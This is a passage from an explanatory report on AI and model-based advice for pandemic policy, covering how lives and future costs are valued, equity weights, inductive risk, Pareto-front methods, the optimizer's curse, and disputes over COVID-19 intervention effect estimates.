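The higher figure is a "value of a statistical life". Economists estimate such values by asking what people would pay to reduce a small risk, or by observing how much extra pay workers require for dangerous jobs. If each of 100,000 people would pay £50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay £5 million to prevent one expected death.

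The lower figure comes from quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a measure common in health economics. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. If the people who die lose an average of eight QALYs each, and each QALY is worth £30,000, preventing a death is worth £240,000.

When analysts base the value of preventing a death on what people will pay to reduce their risk, the value tends to be lower in poorer populations because they can afford less. These estimates also come from small, familiar risks, and people may feel differently about a pandemic. Analysts usually apply one value to everyone, so preventing the death of a 90-year-old counts as much as preventing the death of a 20-year-old. Some people consider this the only fair approach, while others object that it ignores how many years of life each person loses.

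QALYs count the years a person has left to live, so they give less weight to saving older people. They can also give less weight to saving someone with a permanent disability, if the analyst scores each of that person's years below full health. Many people regard this as discrimination. The price put on a QALY is a separate problem. A figure such as £30,000 per QALY is meant to show what a health service can afford, so that it doesn't spend money on one patient that would do more for the health of others. By that standard near-total closure looks very poor, since it gains 7,200 QALYs and its £3.2 billion cost would buy about 107,000 elsewhere. But much of that £3.2 billion is income that shops and workers lose, which a health minister could not have spent on hospitals.

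The result is also sensitive to the value assigned to each death. At £240,000 per death, moderate measures are better than doing nothing by only £112 million. If the people who died would have had seven QALYs left instead of eight, doing nothing would be better by £2 million, and the same analysis would recommend accepting 5,000 deaths.

In *Incomplete assessments*, Bavli, Sutton and colleagues (2026) consider the reluctance to put a price on life morally understandable, but note that environmental and consumer regulators do so routinely. A government that declines to name a price still makes the judgement implicitly. If closure really costs £20 million per region-week and nothing else matters, a government that chooses moderate measures over near-total closure has valued an averted death at less than about £3.6 million.

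### Costs that arrive later

The £20 million covers only the immediate cost of closure. Bavli and colleagues cite US evidence of substantial learning losses from remote schooling, which may be long-lasting. Suppose that each region-week of closure also reduces future earnings by £20 million, all of it 30 years later. Economists usually discount future costs, giving them less weight the later they occur. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, the future loss counts as £7.1 million today and raises the cost of a region-week to £27.1 million. Near-total closure is still the better option at £5 million per death, because its break-even cost is £28.1 million. At 1.5% a year, the future loss counts as £12.8 million, which raises the cost to £32.8 million and makes moderate measures the better option.

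Epidemiological evidence cannot settle which discount rate is right, because the choice depends partly on how much the present generation owes to later ones. Looking further ahead can strengthen the case for stricter measures as well as for looser ones, because infection can cause lasting illness. A planner who counted lost schooling but ignored Long Covid would bias the comparison towards looser measures.

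### Who benefits and who pays

Totals conceal how a plan divides its benefits and burdens. Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling*, made that division part of the objective. They used a mechanistic model of COVID-19 in Melbourne, with one group of people under 70 and another of people aged 70 or over. A computer search then found the share of each group to vaccinate that minimised:

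(1 − a − b) × total days in hospital + a × inequality in illness + b × inequality in vaccine side effects

The researchers rescaled each quantity to run from 0 to 1. The weight a represents how much a planner cares that the groups have equal hospital days per person from infection, and b represents the same for side effects.

With a reproduction number of 3.4, the best plan was to vaccinate everyone, whatever the weight on inequality in illness. But once the weight on inequality in side effects rose past about 0.1, the best plan switched abruptly to vaccinating only about 30% of the younger group, and total days in hospital increased. In the model, younger people have three times the older group's risk of a serious side effect, so equalising side effects requires vaccinating them at about a third of the older group's rate, even though this leaves many people in both groups worse off.

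When the reproduction number was 9 and nearly all the weight was on equality in illness, the best plan vaccinated all the older people and none of the younger ones, which reduced inequality by letting the healthier group get sicker. Zarebski and colleagues stress that such extreme weights do not represent what advocates of equity want. With no weight on side effects, any weight on equality in illness up to 0.95 produced the same plan as minimising hospital days. The abrupt switches between plans are a more practical concern, because two officials with similar values could receive very different advice.

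Concern for disadvantaged people can support either stricter or looser restrictions. *Addressing the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ferranna, Sevilla and Bloom, 2021) compares cost-benefit analysis with utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the well-being of people who are worse off. It finds that caring more about distribution supports stricter measures if the disease harms disadvantaged people more than the measures do, and looser measures if the reverse is true. During COVID-19, both burdens were unequal. The virus was much more dangerous for older people, while Bavli and colleagues emphasise the burden of lockdowns on young people and people on low incomes.

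### How much evidence is enough?

Even an official who has settled all these weights must decide how sure to be before acting. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compares the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. People would rightly demand more evidence for the drug claim, because a mistake could kill someone. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, and how sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, so Rudner concludes that they make value judgements as scientists. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

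The three plans show how large the effect can be. Suppose officials must decide on moderate measures before they know whether an outbreak will become severe. The measures cost £800 million and avert 3,800 deaths if it does, but none if it doesn't. If averting a death is valued at £5 million, the measures are worthwhile when the probability of a severe outbreak is above about 4%. At £240,000 per death, the probability has to be above about 88%. An adviser who reports only that the evidence is "strong enough to act" has therefore taken a position on the value of life, perhaps without noticing.

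Harvard and colleagues apply the argument to the vaccine model. The modellers concluded that, for front-line workers over 40, the benefits of continued vaccination "far outweigh" the risk. No scientific rule sets how much evidence such a claim needs, because wrongly endorsing it and wrongly staying silent would harm people in different ways. Defining "benefits" also requires a value judgement, since the term could mean deaths averted or quality of life.

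One reply is that scientists can report probabilities and options without accepting or rejecting any hypothesis, and leave the weighing to officials. LSE's *Ideally value free coronavirus science* (2020) distinguishes between accepting a hypothesis as true, which is a matter for scientists, and using it despite its uncertainty as the basis for a lockdown, which was a matter for the British prime minister. Only the second requires a judgement about consequences. This division of labour is attractive because voters can remove a prime minister but not a modeller, and because it protects the credibility of scientific advice. *Inconvenient truth and inductive risk in Covid-19 science* discusses health experts who played down the effectiveness of masks to save supplies for healthcare workers. They plausibly changed their standard of evidence because of how the public would respond.

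The reply works less well for decisions made before the probabilities are estimated. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) argues that research involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. For instance, a forecast of between 100 and 100,000 deaths is more likely to be right than a narrower one but much less useful, so the forecaster has to decide how wide to make the range. Harvard and colleagues add that officials can only weigh what a model includes. If the modellers have left out income, later deliberation will not show how a plan affects poor households.

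Reporting options is therefore a good way to leave the final decision to the official, but it does not make the options neutral. A system that outputs a recommendation cannot be defended this way, because its objective already sets how much weight each outcome gets.

### Showing the options without choosing between them

Some researchers try to build this division of labour into the software. They have a program search for the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another, instead of fixing the weights in advance. The three invented plans are all on the front. A plan with 1,500 deaths and 60 region-weeks of closure would not be, because moderate measures lead to fewer deaths and less closure. An agency can discard such a plan without deciding how many deaths a week of closure is worth.

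However, the front can include extreme plans. The invented fourth plan, which doubled the closure to prevent one more death, is on the front because no other plan would result in fewer deaths.

Colas, Hejblum and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to COVID-19 in *EpidemiOptim*, a software toolbox. Their simulator, an extended SEIR model, represents the 12.3 million people of Île-de-France, the region around Paris. Each week for a simulated year, a learned decision rule determines whether to impose a partial lockdown. The toolbox measures deaths and the economic output lost to lockdown, illness and death.

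The researchers compared several ways of learning a rule. Two used Q-learning with neural networks in place of a table of values. One trained a separate network for each weighting of the two costs, and the other trained a single system that takes the weighting as an input. An evolutionary algorithm kept a population of rules and favoured those that no other rule beat on both costs.

The fronts showed a steep trade-off between deaths and financial losses. In one simulated year towards the strict end, about 6,000 people died and the region lost €59.5 billion. In another at the lenient end, about 41,200 people died and the region lost €13.1 billion. The stricter result therefore involved roughly €1.3 million in extra losses per death averted. This is only a rough estimate, since the two runs used different algorithms, but it gives an official a concrete figure to accept or reject.

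No algorithm found the best options at every death toll. The separately trained networks saved around €20 billion compared with some of the alternatives when deaths were below 1,000, while the evolutionary algorithm saved €10 to 15 billion when deaths were above 25,000. An agency that used only one of them would overestimate either the cost of saving lives or the cost of avoiding lockdown, depending on which it used.

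The choice of weight can still produce extreme advice. In the version that takes the weight as an input, the rule always imposed a lockdown when the weight on the economy was below about 0.2 and never did when it was above about 0.8. Colas and colleagues rescale deaths and euros before weighting them, so a weight of 0.5 does not mean that the two matter equally in any ordinary sense. They deliberately leave the choice of weight to decision-makers, and built a website where people can change it and see the result.

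*Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning program with a wider range of actions. The program sets closure, vaccination and quarantine each on a scale from 0 to 10, and is trained to limit infections, deaths and economic cost. Its simulator is calibrated to COVID-19 data, and a single network can produce different strategies for different priorities. In 50-day simulations of a scaled-down United Kingdom, the balanced strategy kept every measure below level 3. When stopping infections had priority, the program imposed strong measures early and eased them as cases fell. It took no measures when the economy had priority, which led to several times as many infections and deaths.

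### What a Pareto front leaves out

That last result follows directly from how the researchers defined economic cost:

economic cost = closure level + 5 × quarantine level × (infected people ÷ susceptible people)

If the government does nothing, both terms are zero, however many people fall ill or die. The formula leaves out the cost of sick workers and of customers who stay home out of fear, so doing nothing is bound to look best for the economy. The simulation is therefore no evidence that doing nothing would be best. The formula also counts vaccination as free. The researchers acknowledge that they did not calibrate economic cost to the real costs of the measures and use it mainly to compare strategies.

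Colas and colleagues count only lost output as economic cost, including work lost to illness and death. Neither objective includes missed schooling, loneliness or delayed treatment for other diseases. Neither simulation runs for longer than a year, so neither would show the long-term effects of school closure even if education were added as a goal. This limitation is common. Nautilus' *What's Missing in Pandemic Models* points out that epidemic models do not cover every way in which a disease and the measures against it affect health and survival.

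A plan can be on the Pareto front only because nobody measured its flaws. Adding goals helps, but makes the front harder to use. An official can view the trade-off between two goals as a curve, but with ten goals, almost every plan will beat each of the others on at least one, so the software can rule out very few.

### Asking the public

If officials choose the weights, they might reasonably consult the people who will live with the results. A survey could describe moderate measures and near-total closure and ask which people prefer, without asking anyone to put a price on life. Someone who chooses near-total closure accepts a further week of closure in one region to avert 5.6 deaths, on average. Repeating the question with different numbers would narrow down the weight. The answers would still depend on which consequences the survey described, and averaging them would hide disagreement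 between, for example, parents of young children and people with weak immune systems.

Harvard and colleagues propose involving the public much earlier, by asking people whether a model is worth building, which outcomes it should count and whether it is acceptable to leave out factors such as race. They argue that experts know more about disease but are no better qualified than anyone else to make ethical judgements. Existing guidelines for health-economic models recommend consulting "subject experts and stakeholders" but give little detail on how to do it. Early public participants in health modelling described the experience as "working in the dark". In *Scientific Models and Decision Making*, Winsberg and Harvard (2024) again raise public participation as a possible remedy. Consulting the public would be slow in an emergency, so an agency would have to collect most of these judgements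 before an outbreak and check whether people still held them once it began.

### Early action, liberty and collateral harm

Much of the dispute over COVID-19 policy was about how to weigh the harm of the disease against the harm of the measures. *A global research agenda on public health and social measures during emergencies* (Ludolph, Takahashi et al., 2023) explains why governments use non-pharmaceutical interventions such as masking and school closure. Reducing transmission prevents severe cases and deaths, relieves pressure on hospitals so they can keep treating other patients, and gives researchers time to develop vaccines.

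This case is stronger for early action because infections multiply. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 2.5, if the government waits one more round of transmission before cutting contacts by 70%, new infections then take more than three rounds to fall back to their level before the delay. Delay can therefore lead to more deaths and longer restrictions, so someone who cares mainly about liberty may also favour acting early. That argument depends on the disease being as dangerous as officials fear, and on officials lifting the restrictions when they promised to.

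People who stress liberty and collateral harm point out that the harms of a lockdown are often certain while its benefits are disputed, and that many of the people harmed face little danger from the disease. Some also believe that people have a right not to be confined, which a government cannot override merely because the benefits outweigh the harms. Scores based on outcomes represent such a right poorly. Zarebski and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot consider whether coercion is justified. The political cost in Pan and colleagues' pandemic objective does not capture this either, because a restriction can violate someone's rights without provoking public anger. A designer could instead treat liberty as a limit on what the system may recommend, for example by removing stay-at-home orders for healthy people from the list of actions, but that is also a value judgement.

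*WHO's pandemic response recommendations after COVID-19* (Von Agris, Bell and colleagues, 2025) examines how the World Health Organization (WHO) deals with this conflict. It compares six recent WHO documents with three from before the pandemic. WHO's 2019 guidance for pandemic influenza said that contact tracing, quarantine of exposed people and border screening were "not recommended in any circumstances". A 2024 planning document says that tracing and quarantine "will likely be needed" against respiratory pandemics. The evidence behind the changes was often weak or absent. For example, WHO rated the evidence in its 2024 guideline on contact tracing as very low certainty.

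The recent documents mention harms, including loneliness, domestic violence, food insecurity and lost income. But according to von Agris and colleagues, they focus on ways to reduce those harms, such as welfare payments, and rarely discuss whether the harms are a reason to avoid the measure. An agency that built an objective from such guidance would have a clear reason to count infections but little help in deciding how much weight to give the harm from closing a school.

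The Brownstone Institute, a think tank known for opposing lockdowns, funded the review, and some of the review's comparisons are open to challenge. The older guidance concerned influenza, while much of the newer guidance covers respiratory diseases in general, so some of the changes may reflect differences between diseases. The review also notes that WHO's 2023 handbook advises restricting movement only if gentler measures are unlikely to work as well. WHO staff have been more open about the problem than the review's conclusion might suggest. The abstract of a 2022 workshop, *WHO's activities to strengthen the evidence of public health and social measures*, warns that lockdowns can have severe unintended consequences and that there is little evidence on the wider effects of individual measures. The documents may say little about the size of these harms partly because few people had measured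 them.

Evaluations after the pandemic had a similar gap. Bavli and colleagues examined 25 articles in *The BMJ* on the British, Canadian and US responses and found that 346 of about 54,000 words, or 0.6%, were about harms from public health measures. The count shows that these articles gave far more attention to the danger of doing too little than to the danger of doing too much. It cannot show that the measures did more harm than good, and Bavli and colleagues do not claim that it does. The Lancet Commission on COVID-19 discussed harms in a few sections but did not carry them through to its recommendations.

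Supporters and opponents of strict measures both appeal to precaution. WHO's 2024 planning document advises governments to be ready to apply strict measures early and for a limited time, on the grounds that early precaution saves lives. Von Agris and colleagues argue that the traditional principle means refraining from actions with foreseeable harms, which would count against lockdowns. An official cannot choose between these positions on precaution alone, because the principle does not specify which harm to guard against. They still have to compare the likely deaths from waiting with the likely damage from acting, and say how much uncertainty about each is tolerable.

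## What goes wrong when the epidemic model is wrong?

An AI system can give bad advice even when its objective counts everything people care about and weighs it as they would, because it judges each plan by what an epidemic model predicts, and every epidemic model is partly wrong. These errors do more damage when a program searches for the best plan than when an official reads a single forecast. A forecast may be too high or too low, but a search picks the plan with the most favourable prediction, so it tends to choose plans whose benefits the model overstates.

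Take ten invented plans, each of which would really avert 1,000 deaths. The model's estimate for each plan is right on average, but has a random error with a standard deviation of 200 deaths. An official who asks about one plan will, on average, get the right answer. A program that ranks all ten and reports the winner's estimate will promise about 1,310. The exaggeration grows with the number of plans (these figures assume independent errors that follow a bell curve):

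| Plans compared | Average estimate for the top-ranked plan | True deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 1,170 | 1,000 |
| 10 | about 1,310 | 1,000 |
| 100 | about 1,500 | 1,000 |

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It shrinks when the plans differ more in true value, a pattern that still held after they corrected their simulation results in 2007. They recommend combining each estimate with what planners believed beforehand. If planners expected such plans to avert 1,000 deaths, give or take 200, and the model's errors are equally large, they should move the estimate of 1,310 halfway towards 1,000, to 1,155.

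In this example the official is disappointed but loses nothing, since all ten plans are equally good. The danger is greater when the model's estimates are more accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose nine of the plans are familiar, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 50 deaths. The tenth is a drastic measure nobody has tried, with a standard deviation of 400. The untried measure ranks first about 43% of the time, and when it does, the model overstates its benefit by about 370 deaths on average. If it also costs far more than the others, the program has recommended an expensive plan because the model's estimate for it is so uncertain.

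### Marking one's own homework

The exaggeration stays hidden if the same model is used to choose the plan and evaluate it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, reviewed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two had estimated the gain with a predictive model. They tested this method on a simulated system that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one, but the method still produced an estimated employment gain of about 60%.

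The common safeguards did not solve the problem. A model can predict unseen data accurately and still be wrong about the effects of decisions that nobody made, which are the ones a new plan relies on. Using one model to choose the plan and another, fitted to separate data, to evaluate it removes errors due to chance, but both models may share a bias. For example, learning methods often pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce, and a search can select a plan that looks better because of this.

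Bastani and colleagues prefer to evaluate a plan only on past cases in which the actual decision matched it, weighted by how likely that decision was. This method requires past decisions to have varied randomly, with known probabilities. The developers of one refugee system have since produced estimates of this kind. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* points out that researchers cannot randomly assign people to most measures other than masks, so epidemic planners can rarely do the same. The same caution applies to the model-based gains reported by Iannucci and colleagues and by Memon and colleagues.

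Another option is to change the search's objective. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that gives up some of a plan's expected benefit for a better chance of demonstrating that the benefit is real. An agency might reasonably accept this, but the method also depends on evaluating plans against past decisions.

### The best plan, a week late

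Even a correct model can produce fragile advice. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) worked out the best plan for a government that can restrict contacts for a limited time, say 28 days, and wants to minimize the peak share of people infectious at once. They assumed the epidemic follows the SIR model, which is the SEIR model without the exposed state. They didn't use machine learning, but a program given the same model and objective would search for the same plan.

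During the restrictions, the government multiplies transmission by a number b between 0 (no transmission) and 1 (normal life). Morris and colleagues prove that the best plan has two phases:

maintain: b = γ/(βS), then suppress: b = 0

S is the share of the population still susceptible. In the first phase, each infectious person infects exactly one other, so the number of infectious people stays level while S falls. In the second phase, transmission stops and the number of infectious people drops. If the time allowed is very short, the best plan skips the first phase.

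The plan deliberately delays restrictions. If a government imposes them when hardly anyone has been infected, nearly everyone will still be susceptible when they are lifted, and the epidemic will start again. The best plan therefore lets infections build up first, then makes the peak during the restrictions equal to the second peak afterwards. This reduces the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15% for values resembling COVID-19 (a reproduction number of 3 and an infectious period of 14 days).

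But waiting means starting while infections are rising steeply, so a small timing error matters a great deal. Early in this epidemic, the number of infectious people multiplies by about 2.7 every week. The effect is easiest to calculate for full suppression, which stops all transmission for the whole 28 days. Solving the equations with the same values gives:

| Plan | Peak share of people infectious |
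|---|---|
| No measures | 30% |
| Full suppression at the best time | 16% |
| Full suppression a week early | 23% |
| Full suppression a week late | 26% |
| A 25% cut in transmission throughout, and nothing else | 20% |

Starting restrictions a week late loses about two-thirds of the benefit, and starting them a week early loses about half. An early start also leaves time to adjust, because the larger peak comes later, when hospitals may have more beds and doctors may have better treatments. With a late start, the peak has already happened before the restrictions begin.

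A plan with one fixed level of restriction for 28 days performs almost as well as the mathematical optimum, which would require officials to adjust social contact continuously, but it is just as sensitive to timing. A mild measure that lasts throughout the epidemic does worse by itself than a perfectly timed closure but better than one that is a week off. Combined with a closure, it slows the epidemic enough to reduce the harm from closing late. Morris and colleagues conclude that "naive optimization is dangerous" and recommend acting early and strongly, ideally with sustained measures as well.

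The analysis doesn't settle whether the sustained measure is worth having. It accounts for the burden of restrictions only through the time limit, so it cannot compare many months of mild restrictions with four weeks of severe ones. The SIR model also leaves out households, regions and chance. But the fragility comes from exponential growth, which also occurs in more detailed models. *Optimizing time-limited non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19 outbreak control* likewise found that the best settings were often highly sensitive to the model's parameters.

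Much of this fragility comes from plans that schedule their actions by date. *Disease-dependent interaction policies to support health and economic outcomes* tested a plan that was optimal for a one-month-old outbreak by applying it 30 days late. The plan then relaxed the lockdown when it should have continued, and deaths were far higher when isolation was 25% or 50% effective. *A simple criterion to design optimal non-pharmaceutical interventions for mitigating epidemic outbreaks* argues that rules based on the current state of the epidemic work better, because they specify what to do even when the outbreak has departed from the forecast. Most of the reinforcement learning systems described earlier use rules of this type, but they depend on knowing the current state.

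### When the data arrive late

In *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, Beregi and Parag (2025) used simulated outbreaks of COVID-19 and Ebola to test how good the data have to be. Each week their program simulates the near future under no restrictions, social distancing or full lockdown, and selects the option with the lowest expected cost. It aims to hold COVID-19 at 5,000 new infections a day. They compared it with a rule that starts and ends lockdowns when reported cases cross set thresholds, and with a fixed cycle of 45 days of lockdown followed by 9 days without restrictions, which ignores the data.

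When reports took a week on average to arrive, the program still kept the outbreak manageable, though with higher peaks. When only 30% of infections were reported, chance variation in reporting sometimes made the epidemic look controlled when it wasn't. The program imposed each level of restriction for about the same share of days as it had with perfect data, so the extra infections came from imposing restrictions at the wrong times.

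With average delays of 10.5 to 14 days or more, the fixed cycle could outperform the program. In some runs the delayed data led to infections 100 times the target. Delays that varied a lot from case to case did less harm than uniform ones, because some reports still arrived quickly. Delays also did less harm with Ebola than with COVID-19, because Ebola takes longer to pass from one person to the next. With a nearly uniform delay of 21 days, Ebola's peak was four or five times the target, while COVID-19's was 100 to 1,000 times.

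An agency could use such a test before an outbreak to decide how late its data can be before it should stop relying on an optimiser. The fixed cycle is a difficult fallback, though, because it requires more restrictions. Beregi and Parag also had to tune its length to the disease, since a poorly chosen cycle can let the epidemic keep growing. In most tests, they assumed that the program had the exact figure for how much a lockdown reduces transmission, which nobody knew in 2020.

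### How much did each measure help?

Many governments introduced several measures within days of each other, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. If a country bans large events and closes schools in the same week, and the reproduction number falls from 3 to 0.75, each measure may have halved transmission, or one may have cut it by three-quarters while the other did nothing. The data fit both explanations equally well, but a program that assumes the second will recommend keeping one measure and dropping the other, and it may keep the wrong one.

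People also change their behaviour without being ordered to. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* applied three methods to US data and found that those without an explicit comparison group tended to overestimate the effects of government measures, because voluntary changes happened at the same time. Deaths lag infections by weeks, so analysts have to assume the length of the lag, and a small error can lead them to credit the wrong measure. Over longer periods, immunity, new variants and the seasons also complicate the estimates, according to *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* (Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2025).

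The best-known attempt to separate the effects of government measures was disputed. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) used a Bayesian model of how infection spreads to estimate earlier infections from deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. The model allowed the reproduction number to change only on the date of a government measure. The estimated number fell from about 3.8 to 0.66 on average. Lockdown was estimated to have reduced it by 81% (95% interval 75 to 87%), but the model could not separate the effects of the other measures.

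Flaxman and colleagues also estimated that the measures together had averted 3.1 million deaths, by comparing the fitted epidemic with one in which the reproduction number never fell. They called that comparison "illustrative only", since people would have become more careful even without orders, although hospitals would also have been overwhelmed. Flaxman was firmer in Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, where he said it was clear that the measures had saved about that many lives. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

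Critics re-ran the published code and concentrated on Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. The model allowed the last measure in each country to have an extra, country-specific effect. In Sweden that measure was a ban on public events, and its estimated effect was a 71% reduction, compared with less than 2% for the same kind of ban in the other ten countries. When the critics changed which Swedish measure counted as last, the large estimated effect shifted to that measure. The change was plausible because the date of the events ban depends on whether it means the limit of 500 people or the later limit of 50. The critics accepted that the measures had reduced the spread of the virus, but concluded that these data were not enough to determine how much any single measure, including lockdown, had contributed.

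The disagreement continued after Flaxman and colleagues published a reply in *Nature*. *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions are Non-Robust and Highly Model-Dependent* (Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2021) compared three models. The original model ranked lockdown as the most effective measure. A second model, based on people's movements, found that lockdown had little or no benefit because transmission was already very low when lockdowns began. A third, which combined movements and measures, found that banning public events helped. The data supported the movement model best. That doesn't prove that lockdowns were useless. Lockdowns are supposed to work by reducing movement, so a model that includes both may attribute a lockdown's effect to the reduced movement.

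*Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner et al.) later covered more countries, 41 in all, and found that stay-at-home orders had only a modest effect. Banning gatherings of ten or more, closing businesses with a high risk of exposure, and closing schools and universities each did more. Definitions may explain part of the conflict with the 81% figure. Estimates like these measure what a policy adds to those already in force, and a stay-at-home order adds less once shops and schools have closed. Some of the original team, including Flaxman, then joined Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues on *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (2021). That study of Europe's second wave included 17 sensitivity analyses, and it argues that estimates which fail such checks should not guide policy.

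The evidence that the measures jointly reduced transmission is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of them. It does not show whether they were worthwhile. *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, expresses strong doubt that lockdowns had no effect, but notes that people can oppose them on grounds of cost or trust without claiming they were ineffective.

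The ranking matters because a system would use it to choose which measures to recommend. Starting from a reproduction number of 2.5, an 81% reduction leaves 0.48 and ends the outbreak, whereas the 51% reduction estimated for US stay-at-home orders leaves about 1.2 and does not. Backer and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the combined effect of whole sets of measures. This is more reliable for combinations that a country has used, but an optimiser can also propose untried ones.

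### An agent that beat every government

In *What If…?*, Mannarini, Posa and colleagues (2022) built a system of this kind. They trained one neural network to predict the reproduction number, using data from 116 countries, and another to predict unemployment, using data from 29 richer countries. A reinforcement learning program then searched for measures that would reduce both, giving each equal weight. It could move each of nine measures, from school closure to travel controls, up or down by one level a week for four weeks.

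By its own predictions, the program matched or outperformed the actual policy in all 29 countries. On average, it reduced the reproduction number by 0.250, compared with 0.025 for the governments. But this compares the program's predicted results with the governments' measured ones. If the network overestimates the reduction for a country, the whole error counts in the program's favor.

For a single country, the claimed improvement is no bigger than the networks' typical prediction error. From 12 April to 9 May 2021, the average advantage was 0.21 in the reproduction number and 1.4 percentage points in unemployment. The networks' typical errors, calculated from the study's mean squared errors, are about 0.2 and 2.1 percentage points. Averaging over 29 countries would reduce independent errors to about 0.04 and 0.4 percentage points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the average advantage.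 But averaging would not remove a bias that the countries share, or the search's tendency to select measures that the networks overrate.

There are reasons to suspect such a bias. The unemployment figures were quarterly, and the researchers filled in the days between with straight lines, so the data contain little information about how a measure affects jobs within four weeks. For Switzerland, the program recommended very strict workplace closures and minimal restrictions on gatherings, although Brauner et al. had found limits on small gatherings to be among the most effective measures. The program may have been right about Switzerland in spring 2021, but the comparison provides no evidence that it was.

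Mannarini and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors affect the program's training and could exaggerate its benefits. They argue that its choices would still be the best available, even if the real gains were smaller. That is true only if the errors don't change how the options rank. If the network overestimates the effect of workplace closures and underestimates the effect of limits on gatherings, the program will choose the wrong measure, and the predicted benefits will be too high.

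A fairer test would use the same network to predict the results of both the actual and the recommended policy, which would cancel some of the shared error. An even better test would record the program's advice in advance and look for regions that happened to follow it. The study does show that a program can search a huge number of combinations and return a plan that officials can read and question. Mannarini and colleagues intend the program to assist experts rather than replace them.

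### Measures the model has never seen

"What If…?" tested its networks on countries left out of their training data, under policies that governments had adopted. The resulting error rates are weak evidence of how accurately the networks would predict the effects of a policy unlike any in the data. Recommending such a policy can cause distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which people use it.

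*SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a sudden change in policy. The models learned from 20 days of mild, mostly advisory measures (strictness of at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1), then had to predict two weeks in which a strict lockdown (0.9) began.

| Model | Error in familiar conditions | Error under the new lockdown | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that learns only patterns in the data | 7.3 | 90.9 | 1,142% |
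| Neural network with some epidemic structure | 8.9 | 34.2 | 287% |
| SEIR model with a fixed drop in transmission after a measure | 10.0 | 21.9 | 120% |
| SL-BiLEM | 7.1 | 10.9 | 53% |

The purely data-driven network was more accurate than the simple SEIR model in familiar conditions but four times worse under the lockdown. An agency that chose between them by past accuracy would have picked the worse model for the lockdown.

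SL-BiLEM is an SEIR model that includes people's reactions to the epidemic. It calculates transmission as:

transmission = baseline × policy effect × media effect × compliance effect

A small neural network learns the compliance effect from case numbers. The researchers constrain it so that people in the model never become less careful as risk rises and change their behaviour only gradually. These limits prevent the network from learning accidental patterns that would not hold under a new policy.

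The model multiplies transmission by a fixed formula, 1 − ρ × strictness, where ρ is the largest reduction that policy can achieve. With the default ρ of 0.5, a strictness of 0.3 reduces transmission by 15% and a strictness of 0.9 reduces it by 45%. The model can predict the effect of a lockdown even if its data contains none, because its designers assumed that the effect grows in proportion to strictness. That assumption is sensible and improved the test results, but the effect of a real lockdown might be much more or less than three times that of mild advice.

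The evidence is also small in scale, with real data from a cruise ship, a boarding school and an Illinois school district. Wang and colleagues could check the model's answers to "what if" questions only in artificial epidemics, where the true effect is known. In all 27 of those tests, its estimate was within 15% of the truth. But when the researchers changed the baseline transmission rate by 20%, the estimated effect of a policy changed by up to 114%.

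The ranking of the policies, however, stayed the same in 95% of these runs. This is encouraging for a system that recommends policies, because choosing between them depends more on the right ranking than on the right numbers. But the runs varied only the parameters, not the equations, so they could not show whether different assumptions about how people respond to a lockdown would put another policy first.

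## How well did forecasts and scenarios guide COVID-19 policy?

Most of the models that informed COVID-19 policy were mechanistic simulators or statistical models fitted to past counts, not AI in the modern sense. Their record still matters for AI advice because reinforcement learning programs train in similar simulators, and any system that advises officials early in an outbreak will also have late and incomplete data. The pandemic also provided evidence of what officials do with a model's output, which no simulation can provide.

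### Did AI spot the outbreak first?

The best-known claim for AI in early 2020 is that BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans many sources for signs of disease, predicted the outbreak and alerted its users before WHO did. Chen and See (2020) repeat this claim in *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19*.

Accounts of BlueDot's alert about the Wuhan pneumonia date it to 31 December 2019. That may well have been before WHO's public announcement, but it was a day after ProMED, a mailing list curated by human editors, had passed on reports of the outbreak. The alert was useful, but it detected an outbreak that people in Wuhan were already discussing and did not predict one.

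AI played little part in the early research either. Chen and See's search found 4,682 articles published by the end of March 2020, but only 11 met their criteria for new data on AI and COVID-19. Two concerned public health, and the rest dealt with diagnosis, clinical decisions or drugs. One of the public health studies used a neural network trained on data from the 2003 SARS epidemic to forecast that cases in Hubei province would peak in early February, and the predicted curve resembled the actual one. Chen and See still warn that relying on AI early in an outbreak may be impractical, because predictions are most needed at that stage but the data are scarcest.

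### Report 9

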